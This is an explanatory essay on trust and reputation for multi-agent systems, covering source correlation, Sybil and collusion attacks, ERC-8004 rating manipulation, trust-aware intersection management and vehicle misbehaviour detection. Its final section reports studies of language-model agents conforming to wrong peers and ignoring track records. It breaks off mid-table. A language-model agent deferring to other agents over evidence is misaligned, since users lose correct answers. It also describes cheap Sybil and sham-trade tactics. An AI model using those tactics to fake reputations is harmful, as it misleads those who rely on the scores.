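Adding up reports is valid only if they are independent. *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* gives the example of Alice, who asks her friends whether tomorrow will be sunny. If they have all read the same forecast, asking one of them would be enough, and counting each answer would make her more confident than the evidence justifies.

Double counting could make a weak record look strong. Suppose one bus has seen the van's fleet make 30 clean stops and tells 100 vehicles, each of which passes the record on to the taxi as its own. The taxi counts 3,000 clean stops and concludes with 95% confidence that the fleet's reliability is above 0.999, when the 30 real stops support only about 0.9. The taxi can spot the copies if each report carries a signed identifier for the meeting it describes, but not if the reports contain only totals.

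Sources can also make separate observations that share an error, for example because all their maps misplace the same stop line. If the errors of n equally good sources have a correlation of ρ, averaging the sources is only as accurate as averaging this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2 between sources, 20 sources provide about as much evidence as four independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above five. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two. A designer who wants better evidence should look for a different kind of source, such as a roadside camera, before adding another vehicle.

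The same problem arises when language models check each other's work, because different models may have learned from much of the same text, and agents with different names may run on the same model. If five models review a program, each misses 10% of the faults, and their misses are independent, all five will miss one fault in 100,000. If half of each model's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all five will miss about one fault in 20, which is 5,000 times as many. A company can measure the overlap by planting known faults and counting how often two models miss the same one. Two independent models with these miss rates should both miss about 1% of the planted faults.

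### False names, collusion and spent reputations

A dishonest operator can also produce agreement deliberately by creating many false identities, known as Sybil identities, that all send the same report. If these outnumber the honest agents, methods that ignore unusual reports will discard the honest ones. Most of the agents reporting may also be dishonest even when none of the identities are false. Teacy and colleagues mention the case in which no honest source has met the trustee yet, so the only agents with anything to report have a reason to lie.

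TRAVOS doesn't depend on a majority, but it still gives a new name some influence. With five bands and no history, a source's accuracy starts at 0.2. If it claims that a van failed 1,000 times out of 1,000, the taxi counts the report as about 1.1 bad cases and 0.4 good ones. Even with that severe discount, 20 such names would lower the taxi's estimate of the van from 0.92, based on its own experience of ten clean stops, to 0.45. The same names would find it much harder to make a bad van look excellent, because even unlimited praise from strangers can't push the estimate above about 0.73. The system resists false praise better than slander. That helps keep the taxi safe, but a rival delivery firm could use slander to keep the van waiting at every junction.

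Vehicles are especially vulnerable to false witnesses because an attacker who controls one car's software could use its 20 pseudonym certificates for the week to pose as 20 vehicles, and all the signatures would pass verification. The taxi can use its own sensors to check whether 20 vehicles are there now, but it can't check reports about past events this way.

In collusion, real members of a network praise each other. The basic form of EigenTrust is vulnerable to this. Suppose honest computers A and B rate each other, while C and D collude and rate only each other. A once got a few good files from C, so A gives C a tenth of its trust. Each round, some trust moves from A to C and none returns, so C and D end up with all of it.

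Kamvar and colleagues counter this with pre-trusted members, such as the network's designers. In every round, a fixed share of all trust goes to the pre-trusted members, and the usual calculation distributes the rest. If A is the only pre-trusted computer and the fixed share is 10%, C and D end up with 33% of all trust. With a fixed share of 50%, they get 6%. A larger share gives better protection, but it makes the scores depend more on the pre-trusted members' views and less on everyone else's experience. Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust sharply reduced bad downloads in simulations even when 70% of the members colluded. The protection depends on keeping colluders out of the pre-trusted group.

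An agent can also build up a good reputation and then exploit it, as the eBay sellers of the fake painting did. Sabater and Sierra simulated a trader who behaved well for 66 transactions, reached 2,400 on a scale of 3,000, and then behaved like someone who deserved 720. REGRET, which used only the last 20 ratings, reacted faster than a plain average, but relying on recent ratings can't prevent the first fraud. If that fraud is profitable enough, the trader doesn't care about its later score. Similarly, a source can report accurately on a hundred vans and then lie about the one that matters.

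### Why cheap names are hard on newcomers

An agent that has ruined its reputation can also start again under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how this affects everyone else.

In their model, players from a large population repeatedly meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name. When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If players can get new names for free, they can cheat, collect the extra point and come back as newcomers.

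To deter this, newcomers have to do worse than established players by at least as much as a player gains by cheating. Friedman and Resnick call this arrangement "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate, and established players sometimes take advantage of them. If a tenth of the players leave in each round and newcomers replace them, established players need to take advantage of newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to about 0.95, so each player loses roughly half a point over an expected ten rounds. Real markets have similar customs. An established eBay seller may wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and newcomers to online card trading had to send their card first.

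In a large population, somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so a rule that punished newcomers only after somebody had cheated would seem fairer but would rarely stop punishing them. Friedman and Resnick proved that, with many players and a small rate of mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation than "paying dues", where newcomers accept poor treatment at first. Honest newcomers are treated worse only because others could be former cheats, and a better scoring formula can't prevent this while agents can change names freely.

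This is another reason for the taxi to give a high starting estimate, such as the 0.98 for a known fleet, only to vans with a certificate. If it gave 0.98 to every unknown name, any vehicle with a worse record could raise its estimate by changing its name.

### Fees, deposits, proof of dealings and known parties

An entry fee is the most direct way to make new names expensive. Everyone pays it, so nobody has to judge who should, and an honest agent pays only once. Its weakness is that people value money differently. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, rich players care a hundredth as much about a given sum as poor ones do, so a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat keeps honest poor players out. For software agents, a fee that a large company would hardly notice could exclude an individual developer.

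A refundable deposit costs an honest agent less, but an arbitrator has to decide when an agent forfeits it. Suppose a false rating earns $10 and the arbitrator catches one in five. The deposit then has to exceed $50 to make lying unprofitable. Honest reviewers may also lose their deposits if the arbitrator makes a mistake, and some will stop leaving negative ratings if the rated agent can force them into a dispute.

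Accepting ratings only from agents that can prove they dealt with the trustee excludes the easiest lies, but an operator can still trade with itself. If a marketplace keeps 5% of each payment, $1,000 of sham trade between two accounts with the same owner costs $50. A seller planning a large fraud may find that worth paying, but the cost rises with the amount of false history, particularly if larger payments give a rating more weight.

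The remaining option is to trust names that a known party vouches for. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that certifies only one name per person in each community, without learning which name it certified. They compare the procedure to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant puts a letter with her chosen name inside and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same with keys. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation while keeping people's real identities private.

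For AI agents, the limit should apply to each principal, because one firm can run a million agents. This requires an intermediary that can tell whether two companies have the same owner. I would be wary of relying on any single defence, because known parties can exclude outsiders or make mistakes, and fees alone don't stop the attackers with the most to gain.

### ERC-8004, a registry that almost anyone could rate

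A recent public registry shows what happens without these defences. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and reached two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. One part of the registry gives each agent an identity, and another collects feedback. A third part, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

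For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record up to 13 May 2026. Most of the 173,473 registrations they found were placeholders. Over half of the registrations on Ethereum had no link to a registration file. Only 3% to 15% of agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed at least one service. The abstract calls these services live, but the classification it describes requires only that the file list one.

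| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file listing a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback without proof of payment or a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
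| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The feedback scores had no common meaning. Some reviewers rated agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label, and several hundred records used the score field for revenue. The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average, and the allowed range is so wide that one record can move the average anywhere. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have brought that mean to zero. Capping scores at 100 would not help much, because one extra top rating was enough to lift the median agent to 90.

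That single rating costs a fraction of a cent on Base. The median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of the rating. The registry bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can send money to a new wallet and rate the agent from there.

To find such wallets, Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer. If A funded B and B funded C, they put B and C in a group that started with A, and they merged groups across the three blockchains. They left out groups whose first funder was a program on the blockchain. In the largest groups, reviewers went through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

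Wallets with the same funder may have different owners, since a platform may set up wallets for many unrelated customers. The method also misses an attacker who funds each wallet separately. The percentages are therefore better as evidence of widespread coordination than as a count of false reviewers. Not all the flagged feedback was praise. Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged records had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

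ERC-8004's specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and leaves it to other services to filter and score the feedback. Xiong and colleagues reply that those services would still have to work with feedback that is cheap to fake. They propose six repairs:

- a standard test of whether a registered agent is active, with inactive ones hidden from searches
- a fixed unit and range for each kind of score
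- a median or trimmed average, with a cap on each reviewer's influence
- a link from each rating to a payment or task that others can verify
- a cost for leaving feedback that rises with its influence, such as a deposit
- a default filter that groups reviewers by funder or verified identity, and extends the ban on self-rating to the owner's whole group

Using the median would do little by itself. Rated agents on Ethereum had two feedback records on average, so three false ones would usually control the median, at a cost of about 17 cents. On Base, the average was about four, and five false records would cost less than two cents. Linking ratings to payments raises the cost of a false rating only to the fees on a sham transaction. The deposit and the limit on each owner's influence address the underlying problem more directly, but they need someone to judge disputes and verify owners, and ERC-8004's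 designers built the registry to work without a central intermediary.

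## Acting on trust at an intersection

A trust estimate is useful to the taxi only if it changes how the taxi moves. At an intersection, it can affect which vehicle goes first, how far apart the vehicles stay and how slowly the taxi approaches. Some researchers have used a computer to control the intersection, while others have let the vehicles decide the order among themselves.

### Reserving part of the road

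Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, replaced the traffic light with an *intersection manager*, a computer that grants or refuses vehicles' requests to cross. They compare it to booking a hotel room. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles, and a crossing goes as follows:

1. The taxi sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, how hard it can accelerate and brake, and which way it wants to go.
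2. The manager simulates the taxi's path and notes which tiles it would occupy at each moment. It first tries a path on which the taxi accelerates through the junction, then one at constant speed.
3. If both paths need a tile that another vehicle has already booked for that moment, the manager refuses. The taxi slows down and asks again after a pause of up to half a second.
4. Otherwise, the manager books the tiles and sends a confirmation, which includes the acceleration the taxi must keep to.

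No vehicle may enter the intersection without a confirmation. If the radio drops a message, the taxi stays out, so a lost message delays it but can't cause a collision. Cars from all directions can cross at once, and in simulation they were delayed much less than at traffic lights.

Cars never arrive exactly on schedule, so the manager keeps a *buffer* of free space and time around each one. A time buffer covers more road as speed rises, and a small fixed margin covers sideways errors. But buffers reduce capacity. A car 5 metres long that crosses a 2-metre tile at 10 metres per second occupies it for 0.7 seconds. The tile can serve 3,600 cars an hour with 0.3 seconds of spare time between cars, but only 1,800 with 1.3 seconds.

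### When one car disobeys

The reservations prevent collisions only if every vehicle follows them. Dresner and Stone think no stronger guarantee is possible, since a driver can always steer into oncoming traffic. They also argue that a car gains nothing by misstating its arrival time, but they acknowledge that an ordinary car could pose as an ambulance to get priority.

A single failure is unusually dangerous here because the cars rely on the manager and ignore other vehicles that their sensors detect in the junction. The manager deliberately schedules near misses, and a car that reacted to them would brake in the middle of the junction. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dresner and Stone (2008) simulated what happens when one car suddenly stops. At a junction with six lanes in each direction and no safety measures, more than 70 cars crashed before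 the rate of collisions slowed. When the manager stopped granting reservations after the first crash, the average fell to about 3.25 cars. When it also sent a warning that reached every car, and the cars began to react to their sensors again, over 60% of incidents involved only the car that had failed.

These measures take effect only after a crash, and only if the manager detects it. Before a crash, the manager gives the same buffer to a car that has kept a thousand reservations as to one that has broken ten.

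### AIM-Trust: more room for doubtful vehicles

In 2021, Cheng and colleagues kept the reservation system but made the buffer depend on trust. In AIM-Trust (AIM stands for autonomous intersection management), each vehicle goes through five steps:

1. On the road before the junction, roadside units record good and bad cases by checking the vehicle's speed and how closely it follows a smooth path.
2. Near the junction, the manager applies the same test, but compares the vehicle's movements with the path it asked for.
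3. The manager adds both sets of cases to its long-term opinion of the vehicle, and passes the resulting trust estimate to a program that chooses the buffer.
4. The manager simulates the crossing with that buffer and grants or refuses the request.
5. After the crossing, the manager records a good case if the vehicle kept to its approved path and hit nothing, and a bad case otherwise.

Nobody wrote a rule for turning trust into a buffer. The program found one through *reinforcement learning*, which means trial and error guided by rewards. It received a reward for each vehicle's crossing:

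- without a collision: 1 + λ(b − a)
- with a collision: −9 times the same amount

Here a is the chosen buffer, b is a reasonable maximum, and λ sets how much a smaller buffer is worth. The 9 is one less than the number of intersections in a training run.

For example, if λ = 0.1 and b = 5, a safe crossing earns 1.4 with a buffer of 1 and 1.0 with a buffer of 5. If a vehicle would crash 2% of the time with the small buffer and never with the large one, the small buffer still earns more on average (1.12), and it continues to do so until the chance of a crash reaches about 2.9%. The program is therefore rewarded for giving small buffers to trusted vehicles and large ones to the rest, but also for accepting some crashes. One crash cancels out nine safe crossings with the same buffer, the same ratio of loss to gain that led to a required reliability of 0.9 in the earlier example. This ratio is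 far too lenient for a real road.

Cheng and colleagues simulated 10 vehicles crossing 10 intersections, or 100 crossings per run, with 20% to 100% of the vehicles untrusted. They compared AIM-Trust with a manager that gave every vehicle a buffer of 1, and with a program that learned to choose buffers without trust estimates.

| Untrusted vehicles | Reduction in collisions against the fixed buffer | Reduction against learned buffers without trust |
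|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.00% | 51.35% |
| 40% | 82.85% | 50.00% |
| 60% | 79.37% | 64.44% |
| 80% | 83.84% | 18.18% |
| 100% | 89.28% | 71.69% |

The paper's text gives the smallest reduction in the last column as 19.18%, but the table gives 18.18%. The figures in that column also vary with no clear pattern, so a designer shouldn't rely much on any single row.

In another run, Cheng and colleagues set λ to 0, so that small buffers brought no extra reward, and raised the penalty for a collision to 40. The program learned to choose large buffers, and there were no collisions at any share of untrusted vehicles. A manager designed only for safety could therefore give every vehicle a large buffer and ignore trust. Trust estimates let the manager give reliable vehicles less room, which keeps traffic moving. But Cheng and colleagues report collisions but not throughput, so their results don't show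 how much the trust estimates improved traffic flow. AIM-Trust may also have avoided some collisions simply by choosing larger buffers on average.

AIM-Trust also looks up each vehicle's own record. With pseudonym certificates, the manager would probably have to use fleet records instead.

### Neighbours as witnesses in a platoon

Cheng and colleagues also tested their trust estimates on simulated platoons of ten vehicles, in which one to three attackers sent false acceleration data. A central authority watches only the leader directly. The other vehicles measure their neighbours' speed and distance and report on them. The authority discounts each report according to its trust in the sender. For each vehicle, it then averages the reports from the vehicles in front and behind, since both watched the same behaviour, and adds the result to the long-term record.

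In one test, three attackers with bad records behaved well, and trust in them recovered slowly. It recovered most slowly for the one in the middle, because the good reports about it came from neighbours that the authority didn't trust. An honest newcomer between two attackers would have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the method detects attackers accurately, but they show only trust curves and don't report rates of missed attackers or false alarms.

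### Crossing without a manager

A manager needs equipment at every junction. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, cited its high cost as a reason to look for a way to do without it.

Vehicles can ask each other for permission to cross an intersection. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller, 2019) describes a protocol in which a car must get permission from the vehicles that have priority over it. In an earlier version, the permission expired after a fixed time, which could cause a collision if the car had stopped in the intersection. In the newer version, permission lasts until the car reports that it has left or the other vehicles can tell from its position that it has. Casimiro and colleagues acknowledge that malicious drivers could abuse the protocol.

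Akbari and colleagues combined trust with path planning in 2024. They used a *factor graph*, a diagram that links unknown quantities (here, the points along each vehicle's path) to conditions they should satisfy. Breaking a condition adds a penalty, and the program searches for the set of paths with the lowest total penalty. Some conditions are ordinary, such as moving smoothly and avoiding obstacles. Others concern trust: vehicles should keep a safe distance, accelerate in similar ways and share accurate data.

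If two robots must stay 10 centimetres apart and a planned path brings them within 6, the shortfall is 4 and the penalty is proportional to its square, 16. When a robot's reported path doesn't match what the others observe, the program increases the required distance. At 20 centimetres, the same path has a shortfall of 14, whose square is 196, and the higher penalty makes the program move the paths apart.

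In a simulation with four robots, three kept almost twice as far from the fourth, which gave 40% false data. Akbari and colleagues then ran a similar test with four small cars in a laboratory. On average, the other cars' closest distance to the dishonest one rose from 0.23 to 0.44 metres. However, two of the three distances between honest cars shrank, one from 0.48 to 0.33 metres, so some of the extra room came from honest cars driving closer together. The method also assumes that vehicles can see the whole scene. A camera system tracked every car in the laboratory, but a lorry may block a real taxi's view.

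### Negotiation tests at Michigan

Cars can coordinate by radio at three levels. They can share their current position and speed, share what they intend to do as well, or negotiate by making and answering requests. In *Negotiation in Cooperative Maneuvering using Conflict Analysis* (2024), Wang, Avedisov and colleagues tested how much negotiation adds.

In their scenario, one car wants to turn right onto a main road while another approaches along it. Each shares limits on its future speed and acceleration, from which both cars can calculate the earliest and latest times at which the other will reach or leave the area where their paths overlap. Suppose the main-road car will enter that area between 6 and 9 seconds from now:

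- If the turning car can be clear within 6 seconds, it can go without asking.
- If it needs at least 7 seconds, it should ask, because it will be safe only if the other car arrives late enough. The main-road car can accept and set a deadline of 9 seconds.
- If it needs more than 9 seconds, it must wait.

Wang and colleagues tried this with two human-driven cars on the university's test track. The main-road car approached at 20, 30 or 40 miles per hour while the turning car waited at the junction and kept sending requests. At 30 miles per hour, the main-road car had a window of 8.1 seconds in which it could accept. With shared intentions but no negotiation, the turning car would have had 7.5 seconds. These windows are calculations, since the turning car never moved.

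The gain of 0.6 seconds disappears if the reply takes 0.6 seconds to arrive, and at higher speeds a shorter delay removes it. On the track, the exchange took about 0.03 seconds on average, which left plenty of time, but it may take longer on busy radio channels.

*Negotiation* (Deng, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains in a simulation where a nearly stationary car wanted to go ahead of one 110 metres away, travelling at 17.9 metres per second. Without communication, the two cars took 11.7 seconds to clear the junction. They took 6.43 seconds if they began negotiating after 1.3 seconds, and 9.13 seconds if they began after 3. Deng and colleagues left the effect of delays to later work.

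Their plan also leaves no safety margin. The second car enters the shared area at the exact moment the first one leaves, assuming the first car accelerates at 4 metres per second squared over 35 metres. If it accelerates at only 3, it takes about 0.65 seconds longer, and both cars are in the area at once. A planner could use the trust estimate to decide how much time to add, just as AIM-Trust uses it to choose a buffer.

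### Merging among human drivers

Human drivers don't send requests, so an automated car has to infer from their behaviour whether they will cooperate. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, studied this on a simulated motorway where cars join from a slip road. (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at once.) Each automated car keeps a trust value for every nearby vehicle and updates it after each interaction:

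new trust = 0.4 × old trust + 0.6 × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the other vehicle's action helped the car reach its goal and 0 if it didn't. Trust starts at 0.5. The car tries to cooperate, for example by opening a gap, when trust is 0.4 or higher, and drives more defensively when it is lower.

With these settings, the choice between the two depends only on the other vehicle's latest action. One unhelpful action lowers even a near-perfect trust value to just under 0.4, and one helpful action raises even a value of zero to 0.6. Earlier actions still affect how much weight the car gives to its neighbours' interests. The outcome measures helpfulness instead of reliability, so a lorry that safely and predictably keeps its speed can lose trust for being in the way.

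Pan and colleagues simulated traffic of 300, 600 and 900 vehicles an hour, with automated cars making up 0%, 30%, 70% or 100% of it. Their headline result, a 51% drop in collisions compared with fixed rules, from 5.2% of merges to 2.5%, came from the heaviest traffic with no human drivers. With at least 70% automated cars, the collision rate was around 3% or lower. Even a 2.5% rate is one collision in every 40 merges, so the simulation is useful for comparing methods but is weak evidence of how safe they would be on real roads.

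Trust-MARL combines trust with learning and game theory, and Pan and colleagues removed parts of it to find out what each contributed. The results are hard to interpret because the table labels its figures as reductions, which would make the full system the worst of the four versions, while the text describes the collision figures as rates. If the text is right, adding trust to learning and game theory lowered the collision rate from 1.5% to 1.2%, a much smaller gain than the headline result suggests.

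### Detecting false messages

Negotiation depends on vehicles accurately reporting where they are and what they are doing. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't guarantee an accurate report. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests detection of vehicles that repeat one fixed position, report a position that is off by a constant amount, send random positions or speeds, or send correct data too late.

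A receiver can compare a message with several things:

- **Radio range.** If a van claims to be farther away than its radio can reach, the claim must be wrong.
- **Signal strength.** A stronger signal usually means a closer sender. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) uses this and the range check, and allows for noise in the distance estimate.
- **Earlier messages.** A van that reports a speed of 10 metres per second should move about 1 metre between messages a tenth of a second apart. A jump of 8 metres is implausible.
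- **The receiver's own sensors.** The taxi's radar can measure where the van is.
- **Other vehicles' messages.** If four cars report an empty lane and one reports an obstacle there, at least one of them is wrong.

*SafeCoop* (2025) uses a language model to make the last three comparisons. It adds the check against the receiver's own observations because some attacks can defeat a majority vote.

Each check can miss a false position. With a tolerance of 20%, the signal-strength test would accept an error of about 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so a van that shifts its reported position by 3 metres would pass. Radar would detect the shift, but only with a clear view of the van. The taxi also can't use the signal strength of a forwarded message to check the original sender's position, because the signal comes from the vehicle that forwarded the message.

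Noise can make even an honest vehicle's message fail the range or signal test. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* therefore drops a message that fails either test but leaves the sender's trust score unchanged. During tuning, a version that also lowered the score reduced trust in honest vehicles.

A source that has recently become unreliable can still be trusted because of its good reputation. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) considers a car that relies on a roadside unit to find a gap in traffic it can't see. The method combines reputation with a faster revision step, so a majority of little-trusted sources can challenge a highly trusted one. This helps when the roadside unit breaks down, but an attacker with many false identities could use them to form such a majority.

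Researchers have mostly tested detectors of false messages on recorded messages from simulations, according to *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026). Such tests measure how many false messages a detector catches, but not whether the ones it missed would have caused a crash. The paper's framework instead feeds false messages to simulated vehicles as they drive and records how the vehicles react.

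None of these checks can test the van's promise to stop. For that, the taxi has to watch for the van to brake.

### What vehicles on the road do in 2026

Robotaxis today judge each other mainly with their own cameras and, in some fleets, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They track the vehicles around them, predict where each will go and plan accordingly. The cars in the Austin standoff had to do the same.

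Where vehicles use V2X, the established messages report a vehicle's current status. Standards for negotiation are newer. In 2024, Wang and colleagues described American and European ones as still in preparation, and a year later Deng and colleagues cited the American one, SAE J3186, as an existing standard. No robotaxi service is publicly known to use it to agree on right of way with another company's cars. AIM-Trust and the Michigan track tests are therefore part of the idea's history and don't describe current traffic.

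Mixed traffic is one obstacle. Dresner and Stone adapted their system for human drivers by keeping the traffic lights and letting automated cars cross on red when the tiles they needed were free. When half the drivers were human, automated cars were delayed only slightly less than human-driven ones. The large gains came when nearly all the cars were automated, so a city has little reason to install a first intersection manager before then.

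### One crossing from request to decision

The taxi and the van can still benefit from negotiating if the taxi checks the promise with its own sensors. Suppose both are 50 metres from the junction and travelling at 10 metres per second on crossing roads. The shared area is 10 metres long, and each vehicle is 5 metres long.

The taxi sends a request to go first. A tenth of a second later, the van replies that it will stop at its line and stay there until the taxi has cleared the junction. The reply's signature is valid, and the certificate identifies the van's fleet and software version.

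The taxi runs a plausibility check by comparing the van's report with its own radar. The van reports that it is 50 metres from its line, and the radar measures 49. The speeds also agree, so the taxi accepts what the van reports about its current position and speed.

The taxi has a record of 3,000 clean stops by the van's fleet, which supports a reliability of about 0.999. Stopping to let the van go first would delay the taxi by about 4 seconds. Slowing down to check would delay it by about 1.4 seconds, worth 0.7 pence at the earlier rate of £18 an hour. With a loss of £5,000 from a crash, proceeding without checking is better only if the van breaks fewer than one promise in about 690,000, and 3,000 clean stops are far too few to show that.

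**The last chance to stop.** *LAST-V2X* (2026), which tests V2X safety applications, assumes a reaction time of 1 second and comfortable braking at 3.5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance at speed v is then:

v × 1 + v² / (2 × 3.5)

At 10 metres per second, this distance is 24.3 metres. The taxi reaches its last comfortable stopping point after 2.6 seconds, but the van doesn't need to start braking until 3.6 seconds. If the taxi keeps its speed, it has to commit to crossing before it can see whether the van is braking as promised.

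The taxi can solve this by slowing down, which shortens its stopping distance and gives it more time to watch. At 7 metres per second, it can stop within 14 metres, so it can wait until 4.8 seconds to decide whether to brake. By then, a van that kept its promise has been braking for 1.25 seconds and has slowed to 5.6 metres per second, while one that didn't is still doing 10. Radar can easily detect that difference.

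| The taxi's plan | Lowest speed | What an honest van is doing at the taxi's last chance to stop | Time the taxi loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go without checking | 10 m/s | Not yet braking | 0 s |
| Check a fleet with a good record | 7 m/s | Braking, down to 5.6 m/s | 1.4 s |
| Check a stranger | 5 m/s | Stopped | 3.5 s |
| Let the van go first | 0 m/s | Driving on, if the taxi declined the offer | 4.0 s |

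The van is braking as promised, so the taxi speeds up again and reaches the junction at about 6.4 seconds, just as the van stops. If the van had still been doing 10, the taxi would have stopped.

Because the van has a good record, the taxi can accept partial braking as sufficient evidence, which saves about 2 seconds compared with checking an unfamiliar vehicle. The van could still release its brakes after the taxi commits, so the taxi should keep watching and brake hard if that happens.

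### Objections to trust scores at junctions

Real crashes may be too rare to support a score. The simulated vehicles crashed often enough for programs to learn from, but suppose one real crossing in a million ends in a crash. A city that observes 10,000 vehicles crossing 100 times each should expect about one crash, so nearly every score would depend on smaller matters such as lane-keeping and speed. Those are good evidence for choosing a buffer, since buffers exist to cover such deviations, but much weaker evidence of whether a van will break a promise to stop. This is a strong reason not to use one score for both purposes.

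Scores could also be unfair to older or more cautious vehicles. An old van with poor positioning will stray from its requested path more often, so AIM-Trust will give it a larger buffer. That is reasonable if the van needs the room, but the manager will refuse it more often because large buffers are harder to fit in. Dresner and Stone's manager already reduces one source of delay by making it hard for cars behind a refused vehicle to book ahead of it. A score that penalises difference itself is harder to defend. Akbari and colleagues treat similar acceleration as a sign of trustworthiness, so a car that brakes early for a child near the kerb could count as inconsistent. A designer can avoid much of this unfairness by estimating separately how precisely a vehicle drives and how often it keeps its commitments, and by leaving caution out of both estimates.

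The last objection is that a central score is a single point of failure. Cheng and colleagues assume that the central trust manager is always trustworthy, although *Trust-aware Control for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2021), which also presents AIM-Trust, recognises that attackers may compromise infrastructure as well as vehicles. If the manager stops responding, cars wait safely, but if an attacker makes it confirm two conflicting reservations, cars that ignore their sensors will collide. Dresner and Stone limit the damage by giving each junction its own manager, but if all the junctions shared a trust record, one false entry would reach them all.

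The taxi in the worked example is less exposed because it uses the record only to decide how far to slow down. If the record is too low, the taxi loses about 2 seconds. If it is too high, the taxi sees less of the van's braking before it commits, but it still stops for a van that doesn't brake at all.

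## How language-model agents judge one another

A language-model agent often can't check another agent's claims by observation, the way the taxi can check the van's promise by watching it brake. The other agent gives it an argument in ordinary language, and judging that argument can take as much knowledge as doing the task.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four agents are asked which property of a sound stays the same when it passes into a denser material. One agent gives the intended answer, frequency. The other three argue for wavelength, resonance and direction, each in a fluent paragraph that cites some real physics. The case for resonance ends with "This is the obvious, undeniable truth." Someone who knows the subject can dismiss that argument at once, but to anyone else the four explanations look much alike. Confidence is a poor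 guide, because a language model can write a wrong explanation as smoothly as a right one.

### Conformity

Language models also tend to go along with other agents, which researchers call conformity. Researchers can measure it by having a model answer questions alone, then again after reading other agents' answers, and counting how often a right answer becomes wrong. How often a wrong answer becomes right matters too, because a model could avoid conformity by ignoring other agents, but then it would learn nothing from them. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right alone, then changes ten of those answers to wrong ones and corrects fifteen others, its score rises to 75, but the score alone doesn't show the ten new errors.

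Two recent benchmarks test this behaviour in groups. According to Zhou and colleagues, BenchForm showed that working together can make a group's answers worse through groupthink. KAIROS simulates richer social situations, in which a model may already have a history with its peers. Even with that history, models had trouble resisting peer pressure and telling reliable information from misleading information.

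A good record of past dealings should help, because an agent that can't judge an argument may still be able to judge whoever is making it.

### Models that ignored the record

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models use their peers' track records. They showed a model five past rounds of questions and answers from two peers. One peer was right in every round, including the current one, and the other was always wrong. They trained two small open models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, using reinforcement learning that rewarded a right final answer. In one version the model saw only the peers' current answers, and in another it also saw their reasoning.

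Trained to work alone, Qwen got 64.9% of the maths questions right. With two peers and their reasoning, it got 86.5%. That looks like well-placed trust, so the researchers swapped the peers' roles in the current round of the test. The peer with the perfect record now gave a wrong answer, and the other gave the right one. A model that relied on the record would have followed the wrong peer, and its accuracy would have collapsed. Qwen's accuracy fell only to 81.1%, and on programming questions it rose slightly, from 86.5% to 89.2%. The model was mostly choosing whichever current argument looked better and ignoring the history. (The maths percentages fit a test set of 37 questions, in which case the swap cost Qwen two of them.)

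In another test, where both peers were wrong in the current round, Qwen's maths accuracy fell from 86.5% to 48.7%, well below what it achieved alone. When Qwen saw the peers' answers without their reasoning, its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 5.4%.

This is probably due in part to the training, in which one of the two peers was always right. Picking one of their answers was a good strategy, so the model had little reason to learn to reject both. Other agents trained in teams where someone always knows the answer may develop the same problem.

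### Judging the peers before reading their answers

The remedy in *Epistemic Context Learning* splits the task into two steps. First, the model receives only the past rounds and writes a summary of how reliable each peer has been. It doesn't receive the current question or answers, so they can't influence the summary. The model then answers the current question using the peers' answers and its summary, which replaces the history.

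Zhou and colleagues also added a training reward to the first step. The model has to name the most reliable peer, and it receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second step keeps its own reward for a right final answer. For Qwen 2.5-3B, accuracy rose as follows:

| Training method | Maths, answers only | Maths, with reasoning | Programming, answers only | Programming, with reasoning |
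|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
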